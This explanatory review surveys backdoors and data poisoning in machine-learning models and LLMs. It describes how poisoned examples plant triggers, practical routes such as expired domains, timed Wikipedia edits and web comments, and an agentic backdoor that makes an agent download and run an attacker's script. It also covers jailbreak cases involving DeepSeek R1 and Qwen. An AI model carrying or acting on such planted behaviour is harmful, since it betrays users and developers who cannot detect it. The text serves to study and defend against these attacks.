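# Backdoors in machine-learning models and their supply chains: insertion, detection and the case for cooperation between rivals

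## What a backdoor in a machine-learning model is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. What the model does in response is called the payload. Without the trigger, a backdoored model (some researchers write "trojaned model") works like any other. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a prompt, or a whole context, such as the country a user mentions. The payload may be anything the model can output, such as a wrong label, a flaw in program code, or an answer to a request it would normally refuse.

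The word "backdoor" comes from software security, where it means malicious code that lets its author into a system, for instance with a secret password. A backdoored model need not contain any such code, which is much of the reason the subject is difficult.

### How training makes room for a backdoor

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Programmers write the general form of the function, and a training algorithm sets the weights. The algorithm runs the model on examples with known answers and computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from those answers. Then it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For an image classifier, the examples are pictures with labels; for a language model, they are mostly stretches of text, and the answer is the text that comes next. Nobody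 writes a rule that a red octagon means "stop", and any such rule the model learns is spread across the weights.

Anyone who supplies some of a model's training examples can shape some of its behaviour. Suppose some training pictures show stop signs with a small sticker and are labelled "speed limit". To lower the loss on all the pictures, the model has to learn the ordinary rule plus an exception for the sticker, and the training algorithm doesn't distinguish this exception from the thousands of legitimate ones that any good model learns. Placing chosen examples in training data to change what a model learns is called data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that a security tool can flag a changed line of code, whereas poisoned data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour.

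Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's objective as a single minimisation, which in simplified notation reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y'\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. An ordinary input $x$ is paired with its proper answer $y$, and an input $x'$ containing the trigger is paired with the attacker's answer $y'$. The first term keeps the model's behavior normal, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, installs the payload. The two terms need not interfere with each other much, because they concern different inputs and a large model has more than enough capacity for both.

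An attacker who runs the training can choose $\lambda$, but one who can only add examples to the training data cannot, because the victim trains the model with an unaltered loss function. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) splits that loss into a benign part and a poisoned part. The share of poisoned examples then plays the role of $\lambda$.

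### Two experiments from 2017

The usual starting point is *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a user who pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result if it scores well on a private test set. They first took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added to its training set copies of digits with a small bright mark in one corner and a false label. They then trained a standard network without changing its design. In one version, the false label was always the next digit up. The backdoored network gave that label on more than 99% of marked images, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for an honestly trained network.

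The team then used 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs to test three triggers, each about the size of a sticky note, meant to make a network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The triggers worked on 90.3% to 94.2% of marked stop signs. The backdoored networks' average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. The team also stuck a note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

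The averages make the attack look slightly harder to notice than it was. With one of the three triggers, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who compared the accuracy for each class with that of a network without the backdoor might well have become suspicious, but a user who outsources training usually has no such network.

Gu and colleagues also examined the road-sign networks and found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. These partly survived when the team retrained the later layers of a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while the counterpart built from a clean network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The effect was much less targeted than the original, because the trigger caused a general loss of accuracy instead of a chosen label,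 but it survived retraining on data the attacker never touched.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a weaker attacker than one who controls the whole training run. This attacker knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few pictures to the training set, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team could. The target was a face-recognition system trained on around 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

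In the simplest attack, the trigger was one particular face. Five slightly noisy copies of it, filed under someone else's name, were enough for a 100% success rate in each of ten repetitions. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%; the clean model scored 97.83%. (Five in 600,000 sounds more miraculous than it is. Each person has fewer than 500 images on average, so the five make up about one in a hundred of the pictures under the target's name.)

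A broader attack used a pair of glasses as the trigger, no matter who wore them, and succeeded about 90% of the time with 57 poisoned images. With a faint version of one black-framed pair, the same number of images gave a success rate of only 7.25%. Results also varied when volunteers wore real glasses. Sunglasses worked every time for two of five people with 40 poisoned images, but for the other three the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200.

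### Why an accuracy test misses it

Both studies report the pair of numbers that the field still uses. Clean accuracy is performance on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the payload occurs. For classifiers, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

$$\Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

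where $T$ adds the trigger to an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. The condition on the right matters, because a picture of a bird that the model labels "bird" is no evidence of a backdoor whose payload is "bird". With language models somebody must also decide what counts as the payload, and Mahmoud and colleagues used a second model to judge whether answers were harmful.

A third number, near-trigger accuracy, measures how precise the trigger is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of inputs with a similar but different signal on which the model still behaves normally. Chen and colleagues had already run a version of this test with the wrong pair of glasses, which never set off the backdoor. Precision matters to an attacker because a backdoor that similar signals can also set off will sooner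 or later be triggered by accident in front of someone.

The digit experiment shows what an ordinary test can and cannot catch. Applied to 10,000 test images, the average error rates of Gu and colleagues give:

| Network and test images | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Honest network, clean images | 9,950 | 50 |
| Backdoored network, clean images | 9,952 | 48 |
| Backdoored network, trigger on every image | at most 56 | at least 9,944 |

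A user with a clean test set can produce only the first two rows, and on those the backdoored network looks marginally better. A few images with the trigger in the test set would hardly help the user detect the backdoor. If ten of the 10,000 images carried it, measured accuracy would drop from 99.52% to about 99.42%. That drop of 0.1 points is within the variation seen in the single-target versions of the same experiment, where the backdoored networks' clean error ranged from 0.05 points below the honest network's to 0.17 points above.

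*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a partial theoretical explanation for this near-invisibility by solving a toy case exactly. The model is a single artificial neuron with a quadratic term, trained on two classes of normally distributed data. The attacker moves a fraction $\pi$ of one class by a distance $\alpha$ in the trigger's direction and flips the labels of the moved points. Clean accuracy is then $\Phi(S) + O(\pi^2)$, where $\Phi(S)$ is the accuracy without any poison. The first-order effects cancel because the poison shifts the margins of the two clean classes by opposite amounts. For a given trigger, using a tenth as much poison therefore reduces the damage to clean accuracy roughly a hundredfold.

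An attacker who uses less poison needs a stronger, more visible trigger. In a model that can only reweight fixed features, the attack depends on the product $\pi\alpha^2$, where $\pi$ is the amount of poison and $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger, so a hundredfold cut in poison requires a trigger ten times stronger. In a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do, the quadratic term can align with the trigger and act as a detector for it. The attack then depends on $\pi\alpha^4$, and the same cut requires a trigger only about three times stronger. This analysis covers a single neuron, which is far simpler than a language model, but Seddik and Seddik found a gap in the same direction in networks trained on MNIST and two other image collections.

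### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. It exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that the attacker adds, with a trigger chosen in advance. In practice, a model's behaviour alone may not show whether someone planted the weakness. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a multi-year programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA to detect backdoors in trained models. False alarms were a major problem throughout. A patch that reliably changes a model's answer may be a planted trigger, an adversarial pattern, or a natural trojan, which is a trigger-like weakness that the model learned from ordinary data. Even a badly trained model that keeps confusing two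 classes can appear to have a backdoor.

The usual measure of a detector is ROC-AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored case a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROC-AUC depends only on how the detector ranks cases. TrojAI's organisers adopted it because their first measure penalised detectors that separated the models well but had poorly calibrated confidence.

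Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model to act against its safety training. They work on unaltered models, and anyone may find one by accident. A backdoor's payload can itself be a jailbreak. For example, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with the trigger.

Most older research on poisoning concerned indiscriminate attacks, which aim to worsen a model's overall performance. An accuracy test reveals these attacks, but a backdoored model passes it. Political bias is also comparatively easy to find because it does not depend on a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne observe that evaluators can expose it by prompting a model repeatedly on sensitive topics (agreeing on what counts as neutral is a separate problem). They treat secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to advance one party's interests across many situations, as a separate and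 more serious threat.

### Poison with correct labels

In the attacks of 2017, the poisoned examples carried false labels, and a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is easy to spot on inspection. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images by how badly each fitted its label. The set contained 100 poisoned images. Someone who checked only the 300 worst-fitting images would have seen about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them plainly mislabelled.

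Clean-label poisoning avoids this. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines a dirty-label attacker as one who changes the label, usually to the target, and a clean-label attacker as one who leaves it unchanged. Simply adding the trigger to pictures that already belong to the target class works poorly. Even at 25% poisoning, Turner and colleagues got above 50% success for only one class. This is because the training loss is already low when a picture is easy to recognise as a bird, so learning that the mark in the corner also means "bird" does little to reduce it.

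An attacker can make the poisoned pictures slightly harder to classify while keeping labels that a human would still call right. One method uses an image-generating model to blend each picture towards another class, and the other adds small adversarial distortions. The pictured object's features then become a poor guide to the label, so the loss stays high and the trigger is the easiest thing left to learn. Both methods have produced working backdoors.

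Clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned examples are correctly labelled, generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that a clean-label backdoor in a small language model needed at least 5% poisoned data, while a dirty-label one still worked about 40% of the time at 0.2%. Clean-label attacks may still be worthwhile for an attacker who cannot change the labels. In TrojAI's tests on malware detectors, the organisers put triggers only into harmless files, correctly labelled harmless, so that the detector would learn to associate the trigger with safety. An outsider could in principle do the same by submitting harmless files that contain the trigger.

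### Where an attacker can reach a model

Large language models go through several stages, handled by different people, before anyone uses them. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, trains the model mostly on web text. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent through fine-tuning on worked examples, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. The developer then stores the weights and either serves the model itself or releases it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

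| Stage | What the attacker alters | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Public pages, code or images that developers gather | None inside the company |
| Pretraining | The assembled data set or the training run | An insider, an intruder, or an outside firm hired to train |
| Post-training | Example answers, preference ratings, rewards | Usually an insider or contractor; sometimes just a user whose ratings feed back into training |
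| Finished weights | The parameters, or the network's structure | Write access to the stored model, or a downloaded copy of an open-weight one |
| Distribution | Which file the user receives | Control of a storage or download point, or a convincing lookalike |

Attackers with easy access to training data tend to have little control over it. Someone who plants text on the web needs no password, but cannot know whether the text will survive filtering or enter the training set; Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". An insider in post-training can study the filters first and write examples to get past them. Souly and colleagues caution that there has been less research on whether attackers can poison fine-tuning data in practice than on whether they can alter the public web.

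Banerjee and Aarne rank direct tampering with weights as a lesser danger because, they argue, deleting weights or adding random noise leaves obvious traces, such as a sudden jump in the loss. That reasoning holds for crude sabotage but not for a careful edit that keeps the loss on clean inputs low, as the first term of the attacker's objective requires. They do worry about a cruder method, in which the attacker trains a compromised model elsewhere and swaps it for the real one.

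## Poisoning the web text that language models are pretrained on

Someone with no access to an AI company can still try to plant a backdoor in its models by publishing text for the company to collect. For the attack to work, the text has to get into the training corpus, and what the model learns from it has to survive the rest of training. For a long time, researchers mostly assumed that the text would get in and studied its effect on the model.

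### Getting text into the corpus

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They found two weaknesses, both caused by a delay between someone looking at a web page and someone copying it.

Many large image collections are just lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads them later. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images each. Researchers bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. They also swapped 1,000 images in their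 own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the total, and a model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Wikipedia's text was vulnerable to a similar attack. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot software worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given article and edit that article just beforehand. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer soon reverted it. The team conservatively estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

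After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten image collections adopted integrity checks, which let a downloader confirm that a file is the one the curator saw. The team recommended that Wikipedia take snapshots in random order, or hold edits back until moderators have had time to act. They also searched two of the image collections for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain method, and found none.

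Wikipedia is in any case a tiny part of what a modern language model reads. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public pretraining corpus, and nearly all the rest come from a general crawl of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at the comment sections of ordinary websites, where anyone can add text to a page they don't own. They estimated the chance that a comment ends up in the corpus as a product of three steps:

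$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers start from, and found that 3.4% had comments. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9% survived conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters for format, language and quality. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would therefore have to post on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and think automated commenting could reach that scale.

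This estimate comes from a simulation in which the team inserted its comments into stored copies of pages to avoid harming real websites. It therefore does not account for spam filters or moderators on the live sites, and it reflects one developer's data filters. The team used the same method to test web advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages. It found that advertisements could not poison the training data, because they load separately and their content never reaches the plain text that developers train on.

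### Counting documents instead of percentages

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison from pretraining still affects the finished model. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of which were poison. They tried four attacks. In three, a trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the confidential instructions in its prompt, or answer harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to make the model favour one product over another or treat a false claim as true.

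The team then turned the models into chat assistants by fine-tuning them on helpful and safe answers and training them on human preferences. Three of the four effects remained measurable, all except the jailbreak, which safety training works directly against. The gibberish backdoor was the most persistent. It worked on up to 100% of prompts when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, and it persisted when only 0.001% was, or about a million tokens.

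To poison 0.1% of the training data for a model trained on a trillion tokens, an attacker needs a billion tokens of poison. If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data, larger models are safer, because they train on more text and the attacker has to write more. Souly and colleagues tested whether success depends on that share.

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The documents trained the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

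The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model can hold a conversation. The measure is perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability of each token given those before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, about as hard to predict as a pick from 50 equally likely options. For 300 test prompts, the team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

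The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published the curves. With 250 documents, the increase at the end of training was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the three larger ones. With 500 documents, it was between about 355 and 460 for all four.

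The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked no worse.

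Part of the explanation may be that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. It can't be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference. Clean documents probably do little to remove the backdoor because they almost never contain the trigger.

### What else affects success

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so for finer questions Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published saved copies from many points in its training. Here the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. The team varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%, and attack success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, from the middle and from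 the very end all picked up the backdoor after about four batches of pure poison. (A batch is the group of examples that the training algorithm processes in one step.)

Concentration did matter somewhat, since attacks needed more poison in total when it filled a large part of a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to train on poison in a certain number of separate steps to learn the backdoor. Poisoned text scattered across the web would be spread over separate steps anyway.

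Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In one run, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took more steps than the last. Backdoors that had all reached nearly 100% success faded at different speeds depending on how the poisoned data had been spread out, but with only three cases, the researchers didn't try to explain why. Clean training also helped the attacker by making the backdoor more selective. Right after poisoning, Pythia sometimes reacted to signals that only resembled the trigger, and these false alarms disappeared much faster than the backdoor itself.

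Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with poison that taught it to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. A formula fitted to the results is

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only three or four. (The team warns that other formulas would fit about as well.) They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the language-switching backdoor. It passed 80% success at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, again whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

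The order of the examples mattered more in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Poisoned examples placed at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them, but they failed when the team used a common schedule that makes each training update smaller towards the end.

None of this shows that a backdoor from pretraining would survive in a finished assistant, and one of the team's own tests suggests that it might not. They trained the poisoned Pythia model on examples in which a German question gets an English answer, as a stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. This was a hard test for the backdoor, because the examples directly contradicted its payload.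 A developer who doesn't know the payload can't count on doing that, except where ordinary post-training happens to cover it. Refusing harmful requests is one such case, which fits the failure of the jailbreak in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. (The "sleeper agent" models of 2024, whose backdoors did survive safety training, got those backdoors from fine-tuning and not from web text.)

### A backdoor that runs commands

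A backdoored model can do much more harm as an agent with access to a user's computer than by producing gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether web text alone could plant a backdoor in such an agent. Its assumed attacker can only add documents to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens, and does not know the model's design, how the developer will post-train it, or the format in which it will receive requests. The payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, and so can use the same backdoor for new purposes on the victim's machine.

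The team trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned each into a command-line agent through fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. All the post-training data was clean.

They wrote the poison as either imitated dialogues or stated rules. In the dialogues, a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the command, much as in Zhang and colleagues' attacks. The rules appear in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change, which states as fact that the trigger calls for the command. The team also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which users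 at that company would type without the attacker's help.

Hu and colleagues' headline figures use a generous measure called Pass@32. The agent gets 32 attempts at each prompt, and the prompt counts as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt contains the command. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that contain it. For the finished agents, with stated rules as the poison, the averages over three training runs were:

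| Parameters | Company path, Pass@32 | Company path, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The success rate depends a good deal on how it is measured. If many employees each gave the 4-billion-parameter agent one request with the company path, about half of the requests would produce the command, not 92.7%. With the rare string, the command appeared in 4.0% of attempts in the strongest of the three runs. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would have been $1-(1-0.04)^{32}$, or about 73%. The actual figure was 20.0%, so the backdoor worked fairly often on a minority of prompts and rarely or never on the rest.

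Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. With the company path, the largest model's Pass@32 was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, the backdoor was already present, but Pass@32 averaged only 30.2% because the model still needed clean training to learn the format in which agents receive requests.

Stated rules worked far better than imitated dialogues, which reached only 3.2% with the company path and 0.0% with the rare string at the largest size. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a habit of responding from dialogue, and later dialogues overwrite that habit, while from prose it learns something more like a belief. Post-training shows the agent how to use its tools but does not correct the belief. Poisoned prose is also harder to filter out, since a technical note looks much less suspicious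 than a transcript of an attack.

The success rates for the two triggers, 92.7% for the company path and 10.5% for the rare string, are harder to compare than they look because the triggers appeared in different kinds of request. The requests with the company path were setup tasks, where downloading and running a script is fairly natural. For the rare string, the team deliberately left out tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. Poisoned models almost never gave the command on ordinary shell tasks without a trigger (at most 0.06% of attempts after post-training), and models without poison never gave it. But the reported controls do not include the setup requests with the company's name removed, so it is hard to say how much of the 92.7% comes from the name and how much from the kind of request. The models did respond to the name as a general pattern rather than to memorised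 paths, since success after fine-tuning was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poison.

General ability gave no warning. At the largest size, poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the model without poison 58.3%.

### What half a million tokens achieved

A poison rate of 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, in this case about 500,000 short documents. At the inclusion rate estimated by Graf and colleagues, an outsider would have to post on roughly 370 million web pages to get that many into the corpus. It therefore matters in practice whether the attack works with much less poison, and Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts to find out. One test used 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that sufficed for Souly and colleagues.

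| Experiment | Poison | Payload | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | Gibberish | After pretraining | Reliable success |
| Zhang and colleagues, up to 7 billion | About 1 million tokens | Gibberish | After post-training | Backdoor persists |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, company path | 250 documents, about 50,000 tokens | Command | After post-training | 0.0% Pass@32, 0.0% Pass@1 |
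| Same, rare string | 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens | Command | After post-training | 1.4% Pass@32, 0.07% Pass@1 |
| Same, rare string | 50,000 documents, about 10 million tokens | Command | After post-training | 0.8% Pass@32, 0.04% Pass@1 |
| Same, rare string | About 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens | Command | After post-training | 20.0% Pass@32, 4.0% Pass@1 |

With about the same number of poisoned tokens, Souly and colleagues got a backdoor that worked reliably, while Hu and colleagues got one that produced its command in 0.07% of attempts. On a test of 1,000 prompts with 32 attempts each, that is about 22 outputs, spread over 14 prompts (1.4%). The trigger had some effect, because the same tasks without it produced no such outputs. But the run with twenty times as much poison did slightly worse, and each result for the rare string comes from a single training run. Hu and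 colleagues attribute the reversal to noise, which seems right, and the same noise makes it hard to conclude much from the 1.4%.

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five runs, across three model sizes and both triggers, and the finished agent never produced the command in any of them. This contradicts Souly and colleagues less directly than it may seem to, because the payloads and the stage of measurement differed. Hu and colleagues' documents were also only about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them held around an eighth as much text. Anthropic similarly points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make the page longer. But the results do show that 250 documents aren't enough for every backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' work, that number was enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when tested before post-training.

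There is also some evidence that a constant number of documents isn't enough for the command backdoor. With the rare string, 50,000 documents gave 20.8% Pass@32 in a model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. If the count were all that mattered, the two figures should be close. Either the extra clean text diluted the poison after all, or single runs vary so much that neither figure means a lot. (At the 0.1% rate, three runs of the same 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, so the duller explanation is quite possible.)

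### Whether larger models are more exposed

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested, because attack success rose with each increase in size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, including the same poison. The trend shows that the same amount of poison works better on a larger model, but not what happens when the clean text grows with the model and the amount of poison stays fixed.

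Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a different kind of poison, which had no trigger and taught models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company or product over its rival. At every model size, 0.1% poison made the preference after pretraining 19 to 21 percentage points stronger than in a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest, even though the largest had been trained on about twenty times as much poison.

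These findings may be compatible. A preference without a trigger affects everyday answers, which are what fine-tuning changes, and it may change them more thoroughly in a larger model. Clean fine-tuning data would rarely affect behavior that depends on a trigger. This is a guess, because no experiment has compared the two kinds of poison in the same models.

The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Frontier developers train much larger models on many trillions of tokens, and nobody knows how the number of poisoned documents scales to that size. Many developers also train the model on a richer mix of high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of this on a backdoor is untested. Some use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed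 the poison for gibberish attacks but kept the meaning of about two-thirds of the false claims written as normal prose, so it might do little against stated rules. Hu and colleagues' command is a fixed string that the model only has to memorise, and no one has shown that web text can plant a payload that adapts to its surroundings, such as a subtle flaw suited to whatever program the agent is writing.

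### Damage to general quality

A developer might hope to notice poison because it makes the whole model slightly worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how fast that happens, using higher poison rates than a backdoor needs and without measuring any backdoor. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase followed a power law,

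$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

in which the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

That is odd, because a simple argument gives $a = 2$. A fully trained clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. A little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the loss rises only with the square of that distance, as $\varepsilon^2$.

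Halder and colleagues prove that smooth models of this kind can only give whole-number exponents, then solve a model to which this restriction doesn't apply. Rare and extreme examples carry much of the useful signal in this model, and the learner limits the influence of any single example. A higher limit keeps more of the signal but also lets in more of the poison. The best limit depends on $\varepsilon$, and the resulting exponent is $q/(q+2)$ when data are scarce relative to the number of parameters and $2-2/q$ when they are plentiful, where a smaller $q$ means more extreme examples. For $q=2$ these are 1/2 and 1. With an exponent of 1/2, a hundredfold cut in poison reduces the damage only tenfold, compared with ten-thousandfold under the simple argument.

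Low rates of corruption can thus reduce quality more than the simple argument implies. A developer might still not notice a backdoor from a drop in quality, because the poisoned agents above performed as well as their clean counterparts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

### The DeepSeek R1 case

Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) claimed in a February blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline*, that web poisoning had already happened to R1, a major reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pliny, a pseudonymous specialist in jailbreaks, had earlier published jailbreak prompts for more than 25 models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a user referred to this work and asked R1 to free itself in the same way, R1 dropped its restrictions, reportedly without any connection to the internet. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the collection. Banerjee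 and Aarne cite the case as a successful real-world backdoor, with the post as their only source.

R1 may well have been trained on the collection, which was public on GitHub, a site that developers commonly use for training data. But the post doesn't give enough evidence that this text caused the behaviour. Figueroa and Pliny did not examine DeepSeek's training data, and they describe no comparison with a model that hadn't been trained on the collection. They report one prompt and no success rate. They could easily have tested the claim by making the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If R1 had complied with that too, the prompt would have been an ordinary jailbreak that did not depend on the collection.

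Pliny also got past the restrictions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max in the same weeks, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. By Pliny's account, that attack worked through the model's search tool, which fetched instructions Pliny had put online months before, so the text didn't need to be in the training data. If the R1 test really took place offline, a search tool can't explain it, but the post about it includes no record that would let a reader check.

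Even as the post describes it, the R1 case only loosely fits the term "backdoor", because the user openly asked for unrestricted behaviour and the training text at most supplied the idea of what that would look like. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, sorts evidence about such attacks into levels. Level A is for controlled experiments, level B for troubling behaviour in a released system without proof of malicious intent, and level C for confirmed attacks in the wild. The R1 case belongs at level B at best, and the pretraining experiments of Zhang, Souly, Hu and their colleagues belong at level A. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public record of an attack that progressed from a dormant implant in an AI agent to widespread destruction.

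## Poisoning fine-tuning data, feedback and model-written data

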